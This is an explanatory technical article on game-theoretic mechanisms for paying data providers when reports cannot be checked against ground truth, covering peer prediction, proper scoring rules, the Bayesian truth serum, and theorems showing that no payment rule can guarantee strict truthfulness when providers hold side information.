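# Why no mechanism can guarantee truthful data reporting when providers hold side information and there is no ground truth

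## What does it mean to pay for honest data that nobody can check?

Information elicitation without verification is a branch of game theory about paying people for reports that nobody can check. A buyer collects answers or datasets from several people or organisations, compares each submission with the others, and sets everyone's pay from that comparison alone. Researchers in this field study when such a scheme makes honesty the reporters' best choice. A group of theorems shows that no scheme can do this in a wide range of circumstances.

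Medical records are a typical case. *Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that reports diagnoses to an insurance database to claim reimbursement. The insurer cannot see the patients' true disease state, but it may have cheap blood tests that correlate with the disease. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020), a buyer with a fixed budget wants datasets from several sources for a statistical model. She has no test data, so she can only go on the datasets submitted. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) adds the examples of human preference judgements that AI companies collect to train language models and grades that students on large online courses give one another.

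The correct answer can be unavailable for several reasons. Matters of taste have no correct answer. A machine's breakdown record exists, but only its owner knows it. Some outcomes arrive years too late to base payments on. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate. She can always make the outcome agree with her own low rating, so the outcome can't be used to check it. The problem is inherent when the data are samples from an unknown distribution, because an operator who already knew the distribution would not need to pool data about it, as *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out. The same paper warns against paying by volume instead, which rewards anyone who can generate plausible rows.

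### The parts of the model

A provider is a person or organisation that holds data or observations and reports them for pay. Each provider privately observes a signal, which the buyer wants to learn, and sends a report, which may differ from the signal. A strategy specifies what to report after each possible signal. The buyer, or whoever designs the scheme for her, announces a payment rule in advance. With $n$ providers, the rule is a set of functions $p_i(r_1, \dots, r_n)$, where $p_i$ determines provider $i$'s reward from all the reports.

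The true state of the world does not appear in that formula. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) defines the setting as one where rewards may depend on the reports, and perhaps on what the designer knows about the providers in general, but never on the truth. It also assumes that providers care only about their reward and not about what the buyer does with the answers. A hospital that profits from a particular diagnosis breaks that assumption, although Miller and colleagues show that large enough payments can outweigh an outside interest of known size.

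Most of the literature also assumes that providers maximise expected pay, so they value a gamble at its average payout. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* identifies this assumption as a weakness of existing designs. One old fix, which Miller and colleagues recommend, is to pay providers in lottery tickets for a single prize, because even a cautious person who maximises expected utility wants the highest chance of winning it.

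The remaining part of the model is the information structure, the joint probability distribution of the truth and everything the providers observe. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, illustrate it with a hotel of high or low quality whose guests each receive good or bad service. The information structure gives the probability that the hotel is high quality and, for each quality level, the probability of each combination of guest experiences. Providers share a common prior when they all start from the same distribution and all know that they do. Each then updates on their own signal by Bayes' rule. A payment rule is called detail-free if it works even when the designer doesn't know the distribution.

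The example used throughout is an item that is good with probability 0.8. Each provider inspects it and sees *g* (looks good) or *b* (looks bad). Given the item's true quality, each signal is independently right with probability 0.8. A provider therefore sees *g* with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By Bayes' rule, a *g* raises the probability that the item is good to 0.64/0.68, or 0.941. A *b* lowers it only to 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, because good items are so common.

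### When the truth comes out later

Suppose first that the buyer will test the item next month and can hold payment until then. She asks each provider for the probability $q$ that the item is good and pays

$$S(q, x) = 1 - (x - q)^2,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the item turns out good and 0 if not. A provider whose real belief is $p$ expects to receive

$$1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on what the provider reports, and it is zero when $q = p$. Any other report lowers the expected payment by the square of the difference between $q$ and $p$. For example, a provider who saw *g*, and so believes 0.941, loses about 0.020 of expected payment by reporting 0.8.

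This is the quadratic or Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts. A payment formula for forecasts is called a scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if stating one's true belief earns strictly more in expectation than stating anything else. The square makes the Brier score strictly proper. If the buyer paid $1 - |x - q|$ instead, the expected payment would be linear in $q$, and anyone who thought the item more likely good than bad would do best to claim certainty that it was good. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive constant, or adding any constant to it, leaves it strictly proper, so the buyer can adjust the size of the payments without losing the incentive for truthful reports.

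The formula doesn't use any other provider's report, so honesty here is best whatever the others do. This is the first property lost when the test never happens.

### A peer's report in place of the truth

Paying providers for agreeing with each other, the natural scheme when there is no truth to score against, can reward them for hiding bad news. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rater who has had a bad experience with a product still expects the next rater to give a good report with probability 0.54, so a rater paid for agreement will hide the bad experience. In the running example, a provider who sees *b* expects a peer to see *g* with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and is indifferent between the two reports. If 90 per cent of items were good, the probability would be 0.615, and paying for agreement would suppress bad news, which is presumably what the buyer most wants.

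The original peer-prediction method treats each provider's report as a forecast of another provider's report. The provider reports only a signal, *g* or *b*. The designer, who knows the information structure, calculates what a provider with that signal should expect a peer to report. Once the peer has reported, the designer scores that expectation with a strictly proper scoring rule.

In the running example, a provider who sees *g* should expect an honest peer to report *g* with probability 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765. A provider who sees *b* should put that probability at 0.5. So the designer treats a report of *g* as a forecast of 0.765 and a report of *b* as a forecast of 0.5, and pays by the quadratic score, where $x = 1$ now means that the peer reported *g*.

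| | Pay if peer reports *g* | Pay if peer reports *b* | Expected pay after seeing *g* | Expected pay after seeing *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report *g* | 0.945 | 0.415 | 0.820 | 0.680 |
| Report *b* | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The last two columns assume an honest peer. A provider who saw *g* earns 0.820 by reporting it and 0.750 by lying, while one who saw *b* earns 0.750 and 0.680 respectively. Lying lowers the payment by 0.070 in both cases, the square of the distance between the two forecasts, so honest reporting is strictly better.

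The general proof works the same way. If the peer is honest, the peer's report is the peer's signal, a random event that the payment can use just as it used next month's test. The designer turns an honest report into a forecast that matches the provider's own belief about that event, and a strictly proper rule gives the highest expected payment for that forecast. The proof requires different signals to lead to different beliefs about the peer, since otherwise two reports would produce the same forecast. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and prove that in their model it fails only by numerical coincidence. Providers don't need to do the mathematics themselves, but they must trust that the designer has done it correctly.

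Providers have less incentive to inspect the item than to report honestly after inspecting it. A provider who skips the inspection and always says *g* expects a score of 0.775, while one who inspects and tells the truth averages 0.798. If an inspection costs ten cents, the buyer has to pay more than about $4.46 per unit of score to make it worthwhile. She can subtract the same amount from every payment without weakening the incentive, but if she wants no payment to fall below zero, this particular rule still costs her about $1.71 per provider.

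### What providers know beyond the signal

All of this depends on the designer's forecast matching the provider's. The two forecasts stop matching once the provider has side information, which is anything the provider knows beyond the signal asked for.

Side information can be an extra private observation. Suppose a provider knows that the item comes from a batch in which 95 per cent are good, and then sees *b*. The item is still probably good, and the provider expects the peer to report *g* with probability 0.696. This is closer to 0.765, the forecast used to score a report of *g*, than to 0.5, the forecast used for *b*. A false report of *g* therefore earns 0.784 in expectation, while the honest *b* earns 0.750, so the provider lies to be scored on the more accurate forecast. Miller and colleagues foresaw this problem and gave the example of an economist on a review panel who also has a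 sense of what the computer scientists on it will think. Their remedy is to ask for the extra knowledge as well, which works when the designer knows what to ask. They concede that it fails for a yes-man who has one impression of a project and another of what the boss thinks of it, because no scoring function can elicit the first separately from the second.

Side information can also be a shared cue, something that several providers notice with little or no effort and can coordinate on, whether or not it bears on the truth. For example, two people who eat at a restaurant on the same night both notice how full it is. The ESP Game, an online game in which two players score points by typing the same label for a picture, pairs players at random so that, as Waggoner and Chen explain, the picture is the only thing they can coordinate on.

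When providers submit whole datasets, their extra knowledge is often about the data themselves: the distribution the data come from, what the other providers hold, or the test set the buyer will use. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers sources such as hospitals that pool records to train a joint model. A source that knows the validation set, the held-out data on which the organiser measures the model, can discard the records that match it badly and collect a higher reward for a worse dataset. Sim and colleagues conclude that the data must be valued using something that no source knows. Even providers who have not seen the individual items in a test set have a reason to slant their data to match it if they know which way it is biased, as Chen and colleagues warn in the 2020 paper.

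### How strong a promise

Papers in this field use "truthful" for guarantees of very different strength, so some apparent contradictions between them are only differences in definition.

The most demanding standard requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, meaning a provider's best choice whatever the other providers do. Scoring reports against a later test meets this standard. The peer-prediction rule in the table does not, because a provider who saw *b* gets 0.945 for lying and 0.750 for honesty when the peer always reports *g*. Collection costs make the standard even harder to meet. A proof in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) relies on the case where a provider's peers submit nothing, so the provider can invent figures and earn as much as with real ones.

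The other promises assume that everyone else is honest. Under that assumption, $U(h)$ is a provider's expected pay from honesty, and $U(\sigma)$ is the expected pay from some other strategy $\sigma$.

- Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and the payment rule strictly truthful, if $U(h) > U(\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$ other than honesty.
- It is a weak equilibrium, and the rule weakly truthful, if $U(h) \geq U(\sigma)$, so that some lies may pay equally well.
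- It is an ε-equilibrium, and the rule ε-truthful, if $U(h) \geq U(\sigma) - \varepsilon$, so that a lie may pay better by at most ε.

The step from strict to weak truthfulness is the largest on the list. Paying every provider the same fixed fee is weakly truthful, since no lie earns more than the truth. But it is useless, because nobody loses by inventing the data, and anyone who finds inspection a chore gains by skipping it. The fixed fee is weakly truthful even in the dominant-strategy sense, so dominance alone doesn't show that a rule is good either. Rules that respond to the reports can have similar gaps. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payments over many similar tasks that make honesty a best reply to any fixed strategy of the peer, but if the peer's reports are unrelated to what the peer saw, every strategy earns an expected zero.

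In 2013, Waggoner and Chen proved that truthful elicitation is impossible without assumptions. In 2020, Chen and colleagues announced a rule under which honest reporting is always an equilibrium. The two results are compatible because the earlier theorem concerns strict incentives and the later rule guarantees only weak ones. Chen and colleagues note that even a constant payment meets their definition of truthfulness. They also seek a stronger property, that a provider should lose money by any report that would mislead the buyer about the quantity she is estimating.

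An ε-equilibrium loosens the weak version further by allowing a liar to gain up to ε. Clinton and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is an ε-equilibrium under a rule that needs no prior, with an ε that shrinks towards zero as providers submit more data. Whether a given ε is small depends on the stakes. In the running example, an ε of 0.01 would be small next to the 0.070 that a lie costs, while an ε of 0.1 would exceed it. The definition doesn't require a liar to lose anything, so the fixed fee again meets it, with ε equal to zero.

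### What an impossibility theorem says

The table shows a strictly truthful rule for the running example, so honest reporting can be a strict equilibrium. Impossibility theorems in this field are consistent with this because they concern a designer who is unsure which information structure she faces.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) defines this precisely. The designer knows only that the true structure belongs to some set $M$. The problem is elicitable if a single payment rule is strictly truthful for every structure in $M$. To prove impossibility, one must show that for every payment rule, some structure in $M$ makes a lie at least as good as the truth. This structure may differ from rule to rule, and the proof need not establish how often such structures occur in practice.

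A harsher result is that some information structures defeat every payment rule. If two signals leave a provider with identical beliefs about everyone else, no payment based on reports can make honesty strictly the best choice after both signals. Zhang and Chen prove that this holds even when the designer knows the structure completely. In the running example, it would apply to a provider whose inspections were no better than coin tosses.

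Between these extremes, whether a payment rule can work depends on how large $M$ is. If $M$ contains only the running example, the table solves the problem. Each kind of side information that the designer cannot rule out adds structures to $M$, such as the one in which the provider knows about the batch, and the same payment rule has to work for all of them. Waggoner and Chen let $M$ contain every structure, and in that case no detail-free rule works.

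## Why can no payment rule be strictly truthful for every kind of private information?

Theorem 3.5 in Waggoner and Chen's 2013 paper shows that, for almost any question a buyer could ask, no detail-free payment rule ensures in every structure that untruthful answers earn less than truthful ones. This requirement is slightly weaker than strict truthfulness, because a question may have several truthful answers and the rule may pay them all equally. The designer first specifies which reports count as truthful for each belief a provider might hold. The question can be about a provider's signal, the probability of some event or an average. The theorem excludes only trivial questions, which a provider can answer truthfully in the same way whatever she saw.

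### An expert among uninformed peers

The proof constructs an information structure in which a single provider, the expert, observes something that changes her truthful answer. Her peers observe nothing that distinguishes one state of the world from another, so they answer the same way in every state.

Suppose the buyer in the running example asks each provider for the probability that the item is good. The expert inspects the item, so her truthful answer is 0.941 after a *g* and 0.5 after a *b*. Her one peer has not inspected it and always answers 0.8, the prior. Because the peer's answer never changes, the expert's pay depends only on her own answer. If one of her two possible truthful answers pays more, she does better to give it whether she saw a *g* or a *b*. If both pay the same, she has no reason to prefer the truth.

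The general argument has the same steps. After signal $s$, the expert's expected pay from report $r$ is

$$\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\, p(r, r'),$$

where $r'$ stands for the peers' reports. Those reports don't vary with the state, so $\Pr(r' \mid s)$ is the same for every $s$, and so is the whole sum. A report that maximises her pay after one signal therefore maximises it after every signal. Because the question is not trivial, that report must be untruthful after at least one of them, and there the lie costs her nothing.

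Even a designer who fully knows the information structure of the expert and her peers cannot guarantee truthful reporting. Waggoner and Chen state their theorem for payment rules that ignore this structure, and they present knowing it as one way to avoid the impossibility. But their proof doesn't use that restriction. It considers only one structure, and a rule tailored to that structure is still a fixed function of the reports, so the proof covers it too.

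The structure lacks stochastic relevance, which Zhang and Chen define as the requirement that, for every provider $i$ and every two different signals $s$ and $s'$ that she might receive,

$$\Pr(\text{others' signals} \mid s) \neq \Pr(\text{others' signals} \mid s').$$

This form of stochastic relevance is slightly weaker than the condition Miller and colleagues used, because it looks at all the other providers together. A signal might reveal nothing about either of two peers separately and still predict whether the two will agree, which is enough to satisfy the weaker condition. No rule is strictly truthful unless this condition holds. When it does, a designer who knows the structure can use peer prediction to elicit signals truthfully, as long as she scores each provider against all the other reports together. Asking more questions, or asking them over several rounds, doesn't let her succeed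 in any additional structures.

### Is the expert's case too special to matter?

A buyer would be unlikely to compare an expert with people who have seen nothing. Zhang and Chen regard stochastic relevance as a weak requirement that most real situations probably meet. This is a fair reason not to read much into the theorem alone, since a single absurd information structure is enough to prove it.

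Comparing an expert's report with her peers' reports cannot strictly reward truthfulness if the peers know nothing that distinguishes her signals from one another, even if they know a lot about other things. Suppose a radiologist can tell apart two kinds of shadow that look the same to her colleagues and are equally likely to appear beside anything else the colleagues notice. However competent her colleagues are, no comparison with their reports can strictly reward her for saying which kind she saw. Waggoner and Chen therefore attribute the difficulty to expert knowledge, which is often what a buyer most wants to pay for.

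The incentive to report truthfully can also become very weak without disappearing. Suppose the peers in the running example do inspect the item but are right only 55 per cent of the time, while the expert is still right 80 per cent of the time. She should then expect a peer to report *g* with probability 0.544 if she sees *g* and 0.5 if she sees *b*. These probabilities differ, so stochastic relevance holds, but lying lowers her expected payment by only about 0.002, compared with 0.070 when the peers were as accurate as she was. The buyer would have to multiply every payment by 36 to restore the original incentive.

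### Two priors that produce the same belief

The designer's ignorance creates another problem, even when all peers are informed. Suppose all providers inspect the item with accuracy 0.8, and the designer knows this but doesn't know how common good items are.

If 80 per cent of items are good, a provider who sees *b* believes that the item is good with probability 0.5, and so expects a peer to report *g* with probability 0.5. If only 20 per cent are good, a provider who sees *g* believes that the item is good with probability

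$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5,$$

and she too expects a peer to report *g* with probability 0.5. The two providers have seen opposite things and hold the same belief about their peers.

A rule that asks only for signals pays $p(r, r')$ when the provider reports $r$ and the peer reports $r'$. To be strictly truthful when good items are common, it must satisfy

$$\tfrac12\, p(b,g) + \tfrac12\, p(b,b) > \tfrac12\, p(g,g) + \tfrac12\, p(g,b).$$

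To be strictly truthful when good items are rare, the rule must satisfy the same inequality with the sign reversed, and no choice of the four payments satisfies both. Adding peers doesn't help, because in both cases the provider thinks the item is equally likely to be good or bad and knows that every peer has accuracy 0.8. She therefore has the same beliefs about her peers in both cases, however many there are.

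Neither structure is degenerate, since the two signals lead to different forecasts, 0.765 and 0.5 under the high prior and 0.5 and 0.235 under the low one. A designer who knew the prior could therefore write a working peer-prediction rule in either case, but she can't write one signal-only rule that works for both. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) credits Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings with first stating, in 2011, that no signal-only rule is truthful in all stochastically relevant structures.

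*Information Elicitation Mechanisms for Statistical Estimation* (Kong, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2020) proves the same impossibility for measurements. A buyer wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, and each provider holds one noisy measurement. The providers share a normal prior for the mean, but the buyer doesn't know that prior. No rule that asks only for the measurements is strictly truthful for all such priors, however many providers there are. For example, if the prior and the noise both have variance 1, a provider expects a peer's measurement to be halfway between her own and the prior mean. A provider who measures 4 when the prior mean is 0 expects 2, and so does one who measures 2 when the prior mean is 2. Both are also equally uncertain, so they have the same beliefs about the peer's measurement, and no payment rule can make 4 the strictly best report for one and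 2 the strictly best report for the other.

The exception is a completely flat prior, under which a provider expects a peer's measurement to equal her own. Kong and colleagues show that rewarding her for being closer than a competitor to a third provider's report works in this case. They also show that when measuring takes effort, no signal-only rule, including the fixed fee, makes honesty even a weak equilibrium for all the normal priors.

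### A private second opinion

The provider who knew about the good batch had a reason to lie even though the designer's prior was correct. A second opinion also gives a provider a reason to lie, and it can be harder to allow for. Suppose a provider in the running example sees *b* but has also read an independent assessment, right with probability 0.8, that rates the item as good. The two pieces of evidence are equally strong and cancel out, so her probability that the item is good returns to the prior of 0.8, and she expects a peer to report *g* with probability 0.68.

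Her belief is closer to 0.765, the forecast behind a report of *g*, than to 0.5. She earns 0.775 if she falsely reports *g* and 0.750 if she honestly reports *b*, so she gains about 0.025 by lying. The buyer loses an independent inspection and receives a repeat of an assessment the buyer may already have.

With these numbers, the designer can't correct for the assessment even if she learns of it. A provider who saw *g* and read an unfavourable assessment also ends up at 0.8 and also expects a peer to report *g* with probability 0.68. The two providers hold identical beliefs about everyone else, but honesty requires different reports from them. By Zhang and Chen's argument, no payment rule can then make both honest reports strictly best, however much the designer knows. Asking for the assessment along with the inspection, as Miller and colleagues would recommend, doesn't help, because the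 two combinations still produce the same beliefs.

Ordinary ratings raise the same difficulty. Waggoner and Chen point out that two diners who both think a restaurant deserves four stars may disagree about what others will think of it, since one may be hard to please and the other especially fond of Chinese food. For peer prediction to work, diners must report everything about the visit that shapes their beliefs about the other ratings, not just a star rating, and the designer needs a model of how each possible answer relates to every other.

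### How beliefs must be divided

The exact tie in the second-opinion example depends on the inspection and the assessment being equally accurate, but the problem extends beyond that case. Under the signal-only rule in the running example, a provider's expected pay from each report is linear in $x$, the probability she assigns to her peer reporting *g*. The two reports have equal expected pay at $x$ = 0.632, midway between the two forecasts. Whatever she saw, she does best to report *g* if her $x$ is above this cutoff and *b* if it is below.

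Any signal-only rule with two possible reports and one peer has at most one such cutoff. The designer can choose only where it lies and which report goes on which side. Honesty is strictly best only if every belief that can follow a *g* falls on one side and every belief that can follow a *b* falls on the other.

This lets us calculate the range of priors a rule can cover. The rule written for a prior of 0.8 stays strictly truthful for any prior between about 0.39 and 0.91. Moving the cutoff shifts this range, but with inspections of accuracy 0.8, the odds at the top are always 16 times the odds at the bottom. The priors 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which are exactly 16 times apart. A single rule can therefore reach both only at the endpoints of its range, where it is no longer strictly truthful.

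The second opinion can be handled in the same way:

- If the assessment has an accuracy below about 0.72, the original rule still works, because a favourable assessment can't lift a provider who saw *b* above the cutoff.
- Between 0.72 and 0.8, the original rule fails, but a designer who knows about the assessment can raise the cutoff and restore honesty.
- Above 0.8, no cutoff works. With an accuracy of 0.9, a provider who saw *b* expects a peer to report *g* with probability 0.26 or 0.74, depending on the assessment, and one who saw *g* puts it at 0.58 or 0.80. The beliefs that call for *b* lie on both sides of one that calls for *g*.

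So a signal-only rule fails for a whole range of accuracies, not just at one special value. When the accuracy is above 0.8, the designer could still succeed by asking for both the signal and the assessment, but only if she knew that the assessment existed and how accurate it was.

Frongillo and Witkowski extend this analysis to any number of signals. With three signals, a provider's belief about a peer is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each signal, and a payment rule divides the triangle into regions according to the best report. They prove that the regions always form a power diagram, and that every power diagram comes from some payment rule. A power diagram resembles a map that assigns each address to its nearest fire station, except that each station has a handicap that enlarges or shrinks its district. If report $s$ has location $v_s$ and handicap $w_s$,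 its region contains the beliefs $q$ for which $s$ gives the smallest value of

$$\lVert q - v_s \rVert^2 - w_s.$$

The connection with payments takes one line. Let $v_s$ be the list of payments for report $s$, one for each possible peer report, and let $w_s = \lVert v_s \rVert^2$. Then

$$\lVert q - v_s \rVert^2 - w_s = \lVert q \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot v_s,$$

and $q \cdot v_s$ is the expected pay from reporting $s$ under belief $q$. The report with the smallest adjusted distance is therefore the one with the highest expected pay.

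The regions of a power diagram have straight borders and no indentations, so if two beliefs lead to the same report, every belief on the line between them must lead to it too. Zheng and colleagues restate the condition for a designer who faces a set $M$ of possible structures. For each signal, she collects all the beliefs that could follow it under any structure in $M$. A strictly truthful signal-only rule exists exactly when one power diagram places each collection in its own region. If two collections share any belief, no such rule exists, which is the general form of the two-prior argument. Each structure added to $M$ can make the collections harder to separate.

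Frongillo and Witkowski largely rule out avoiding these problems with a cleverer signal-only rule. They show that every such rule is equivalent to the original peer-prediction method with some choice of scoring rule and forecasts. When the regions fill the whole space of beliefs and meet at one interior point, the payments are also unique, apart from rescaling and adding an amount that depends only on the peer's report. Once a designer has chosen which beliefs to treat as evidence of which signal, she has little left to choose. Encouragingly, providers don't need to share a prior or agree about anything, as long as each one's beliefs fall in the right regions.

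Those regions are hard to match when impressions come in degrees. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who form a fine-grained impression of an essay but can only pass or fail it. Each impression is the sum of a shared component and a personal one, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The teacher asks graders to pass essays that they rate above 0.1, and pays them for agreeing with a peer. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay, but she puts the probability that her peer will pass it at only about 0.48, so she expects to earn more by failing it. If she knew only that her impression was above 0.1, she would put that probability at 0.64 and would do better to pass the essay.

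Once graders near the line start failing essays, the effective standard rises, which leaves other graders just above it. If graders are paid for agreement, the standard keeps rising until everyone fails everything. Under more sophisticated rules, the standard in this example settles at zero, which fails half of the essays regardless of the standard the teacher wanted. A teacher who knew the distribution could choose payments whose cutoff matched her standard, but otherwise the payment rule determines what "pass" means. Frongillo and colleagues find similar behaviour with skewed distributions and other reporting scales, so this kind of misreporting can arise simply because graders notice more than the form lets them report.

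### Learning the prior from other tasks

A designer who doesn't know the information structure may be able to infer it from the reports, for example by having the providers inspect many similar items. An honest peer reports *g* for 68 per cent of items under the high prior and 32 per cent under the low prior, so the designer can tell which prior applies from the peer's other reports.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 that uses this. It pays a provider 1 if her report matches the peer's report on the same item, and subtracts 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different item. Under the high prior, a provider who sees *b* expects to earn 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 from an honest report and 0.5 − 0.68 = −0.18 from a false *g*. Under the low prior, a provider who sees *g* expects 0.18 from an honest report and −0.18 from a false *b*. The rule is strictly truthful in both cases,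 so the two-prior argument does not rule it out.

Zheng and colleagues analyze this for rules that pay for each report separately, a class that includes every strictly truthful many-task rule they know of. For each overall distribution of the peers' reports, a power diagram must separate the beliefs that call for different reports. This is easier than before because the diagram can change with the distribution, but its locations and handicaps must be affine functions (linear, plus a constant) of the joint distribution of the peers' reports on the other tasks. They must be affine because a payment can depend only on the reports that arrive, and its expected value averages over them.

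Even with many tasks, the designer needs some prior knowledge. Suppose half of all items are good, and the designer can't rule out that a provider reads her instrument backwards and sees *b* for most good items. An ordinary provider who sees *g* and a backwards one who sees *b* both expect a peer to report *g* with probability 0.68, and the peers' overall reports are the same in both cases. With more tasks, the designer can learn that the provider's reports are related to her peers', but not what each of her reports means. Zheng and colleagues prove a corresponding necessary condition for general many-task rules: the designer must be able to label a provider's reports correctly from how they vary with everyone else's. The tasks must also be independent draws from one distribution.

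A private second opinion can still make lying profitable when providers report on many tasks. A provider who saw *b* and read a favourable assessment of accuracy 0.8 expects a peer to report *g* with probability 0.68, which equals the peer's average rate. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, either report then earns her zero in expectation. If the assessment is more accurate than 0.8, she strictly prefers to lie. In 2026, Aznag and colleagues still counted few mechanisms that had good incentive properties without assuming anything about the information structure.

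### When a provider can influence what others see

All these results assume that the provider cannot affect what its peers observe. Sometimes it can, as when a job applicant makes an impression on the people who will write her references. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which independent operators supply services such as bandwidth or sensor readings for pay. One provider, the source, knows a fact $x$ that the designer wants to learn. Several observers receive signals about $x$, and the source can choose the distribution of those signals from a set $L_x$ that depends on $x$.

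The source is identifiable if no distribution is in the sets for two different facts. The paper proves that without identifiability, no mechanism makes honesty a strict equilibrium, even if the designer knows all the sets. Suppose the source can use a distribution $D$ both when the fact is $x_1$ and when it is $x_2$. If it uses $D$, the observers' honest reports look the same in both cases, so the expected pay for either claim doesn't depend on which fact is true. Strict honesty would require claiming $x_1$ to pay more than claiming $x_2$ when the fact is $x_1$, and less when the fact is $x_2$, which is impossible if the expected pay is the same in both cases.

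A server's location is one example. Observers estimate its distance from the time it takes to reply, so the server can appear farther away by delaying its replies, but it can't appear closer. If observers are at kilometres 0 and 10 of a straight road, a server at kilometre 12 is 12 and 2 kilometres from them. By delaying its replies, it can produce readings of 15 and 5, exactly those of a server at kilometre 15. A server at kilometre 4 is 4 and 6 kilometres from the observers. It can't pass for one at kilometre 5, which would have readings of 5 and 5, because it can't reduce the second reading from 6 to 5. In general, a source's location is identifiable if and only if the observers surround every place where it could be.

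When the source is identifiable and the observers' signals are informative about one another, Milionis and colleagues construct a mechanism in which honesty is a strict equilibrium and the designer needs no prior. If some observers collude with the source, the source must be identifiable from the remaining observers alone. For example, if the server's owner also controlled the observer at kilometre 10, the server at kilometre 4 could claim to be anywhere farther along the road.

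### Asking providers to forecast one another

The designer can also ask the providers directly for what she doesn't know. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each provider for her signal and for a forecast of how the other providers will answer. It pays for accurate forecasts with a proper scoring rule. It also pays for each signal report $r$ according to

$$\log \frac{\text{share of providers who report } r}{\text{geometric mean of the shares they forecast for } r}.$$

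A report earns more when it is more common than the providers collectively expected.

Asking providers to forecast the share of *g* reports avoids the two-prior argument because the forecasts reveal the prior. When good items are common, honest peers forecast 0.765 or 0.5, depending on their signal. When good items are rare, they forecast 0.5 or 0.235. A provider who saw *b* in the first case and one who saw *g* in the second still have the same expectations about their peers' signals, but they now expect different forecasts from those peers, and a payment rule can use that difference.

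The following figures are the expected payments for a signal report in a large population, when 80 per cent of items are good and everyone else is honest.

| What the provider knows | Belief that the item is good | Expected pay for reporting *g* | Expected pay for reporting *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw *g* | 0.941 | 0.064 | −0.258 |
| Saw *b* | 0.5 | −0.436 | 0.154 |
| Saw *b*, read a favourable assessment | 0.8 | −0.096 | −0.126 |

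In the first two rows, the mechanism works without any information from the designer. In the last row, the provider with the second opinion earns 0.030 more by reporting *g*.

The designer no longer needs to know the information structure, but the providers must share one of a particular kind. They need a common prior, their signals must be independent draws from the same distribution once the truth is fixed, and providers who receive the same signal must hold the same belief. Private side information directly violates the last requirement. The original version of the mechanism also needs a very large number of providers.

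Later designs relax some of these conditions. Zhang and Chen propose a mechanism for three or more providers in which each provider's signal report goes to a second provider, who then forecasts the signals of the rest. The first provider's pay depends on how good that forecast is, so a false report misleads the forecaster and lowers the first provider's pay. Signals don't have to be independent given the truth, but the mechanism requires a condition slightly stronger than stochastic relevance, since a provider's signal must give some forecaster new information about a third provider. The forecaster must also interpret a reported *b* correctly, which he can't do if he doesn't know about the assessment. With three providers and a quadratic score, the provider with the second opinion again does better to report *g*, though only by about 0.004.

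Kong and colleagues get around their own impossibility result in a similar way. They ask each provider for a forecast of the mean as well as the measurement, and penalise providers whose two answers are inconsistent. The consistency test is based on other providers' answers, so it relies on everyone having started from the same normal prior.

Forecasts don't help in the two cases where even a fully informed designer fails. The expert's uninformed peers give forecasts as constant as their other answers. A provider who saw *g* but read an unfavourable assessment also belongs in the last row of the table. She has the same belief as a provider who saw *b* and read a favourable one, so both would submit the same forecasts. Reporting *g* is honest for the first provider and a lie for the second, but any change to the payments that makes the second strictly prefer reporting *b* makes the first prefer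 it too.

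## Can honesty at least be made the best-paid outcome?

A strictly truthful rule makes honesty a provider's best choice when the others are honest, but they may not be. Under the running example's peer-prediction rule, two providers who always report *g* without looking at the item each earn 0.945. If one of them switched to *b*, it would lower that provider's payment to 0.750. Two honest providers average only 0.798, and they have to inspect the item.

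A different scoring rule would not help. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, credit Jurca and Faltings with proving in 2005 that, for two providers, two signals and one item, every truthful rule based only on reported signals has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

The argument is short when, as in the running example, seeing *g* makes a provider more confident that her peer will report *g*. Her expected gain from reporting *g* instead of *b* is linear in the probability $x$ that the peer reports *g*. Strict truthfulness requires this gain to be positive after she sees *g*, when $x$ is higher, and negative after she sees *b*, when $x$ is lower. Because the gain is linear, it must also be positive at $x = 1$ and negative at $x = 0$. Matching the peer therefore pays more than failing to match, whichever report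 the peer makes, so "always *g*" and "always *b*" are both equilibria. Honest providers sometimes fail to match, so on average they earn less than they would in the better-paid of these two equilibria.

### Why an uninformative equilibrium always exists

Theorem 3.3 in Waggoner and Chen extends part of this to any number of providers and any kind of report. It compares the original game, under any payment rule and any information structure, with a simpler game that has the same providers, reports and payments but in which nobody observes anything. The original game has an uninformative equilibrium if and only if the simpler game has an equilibrium.

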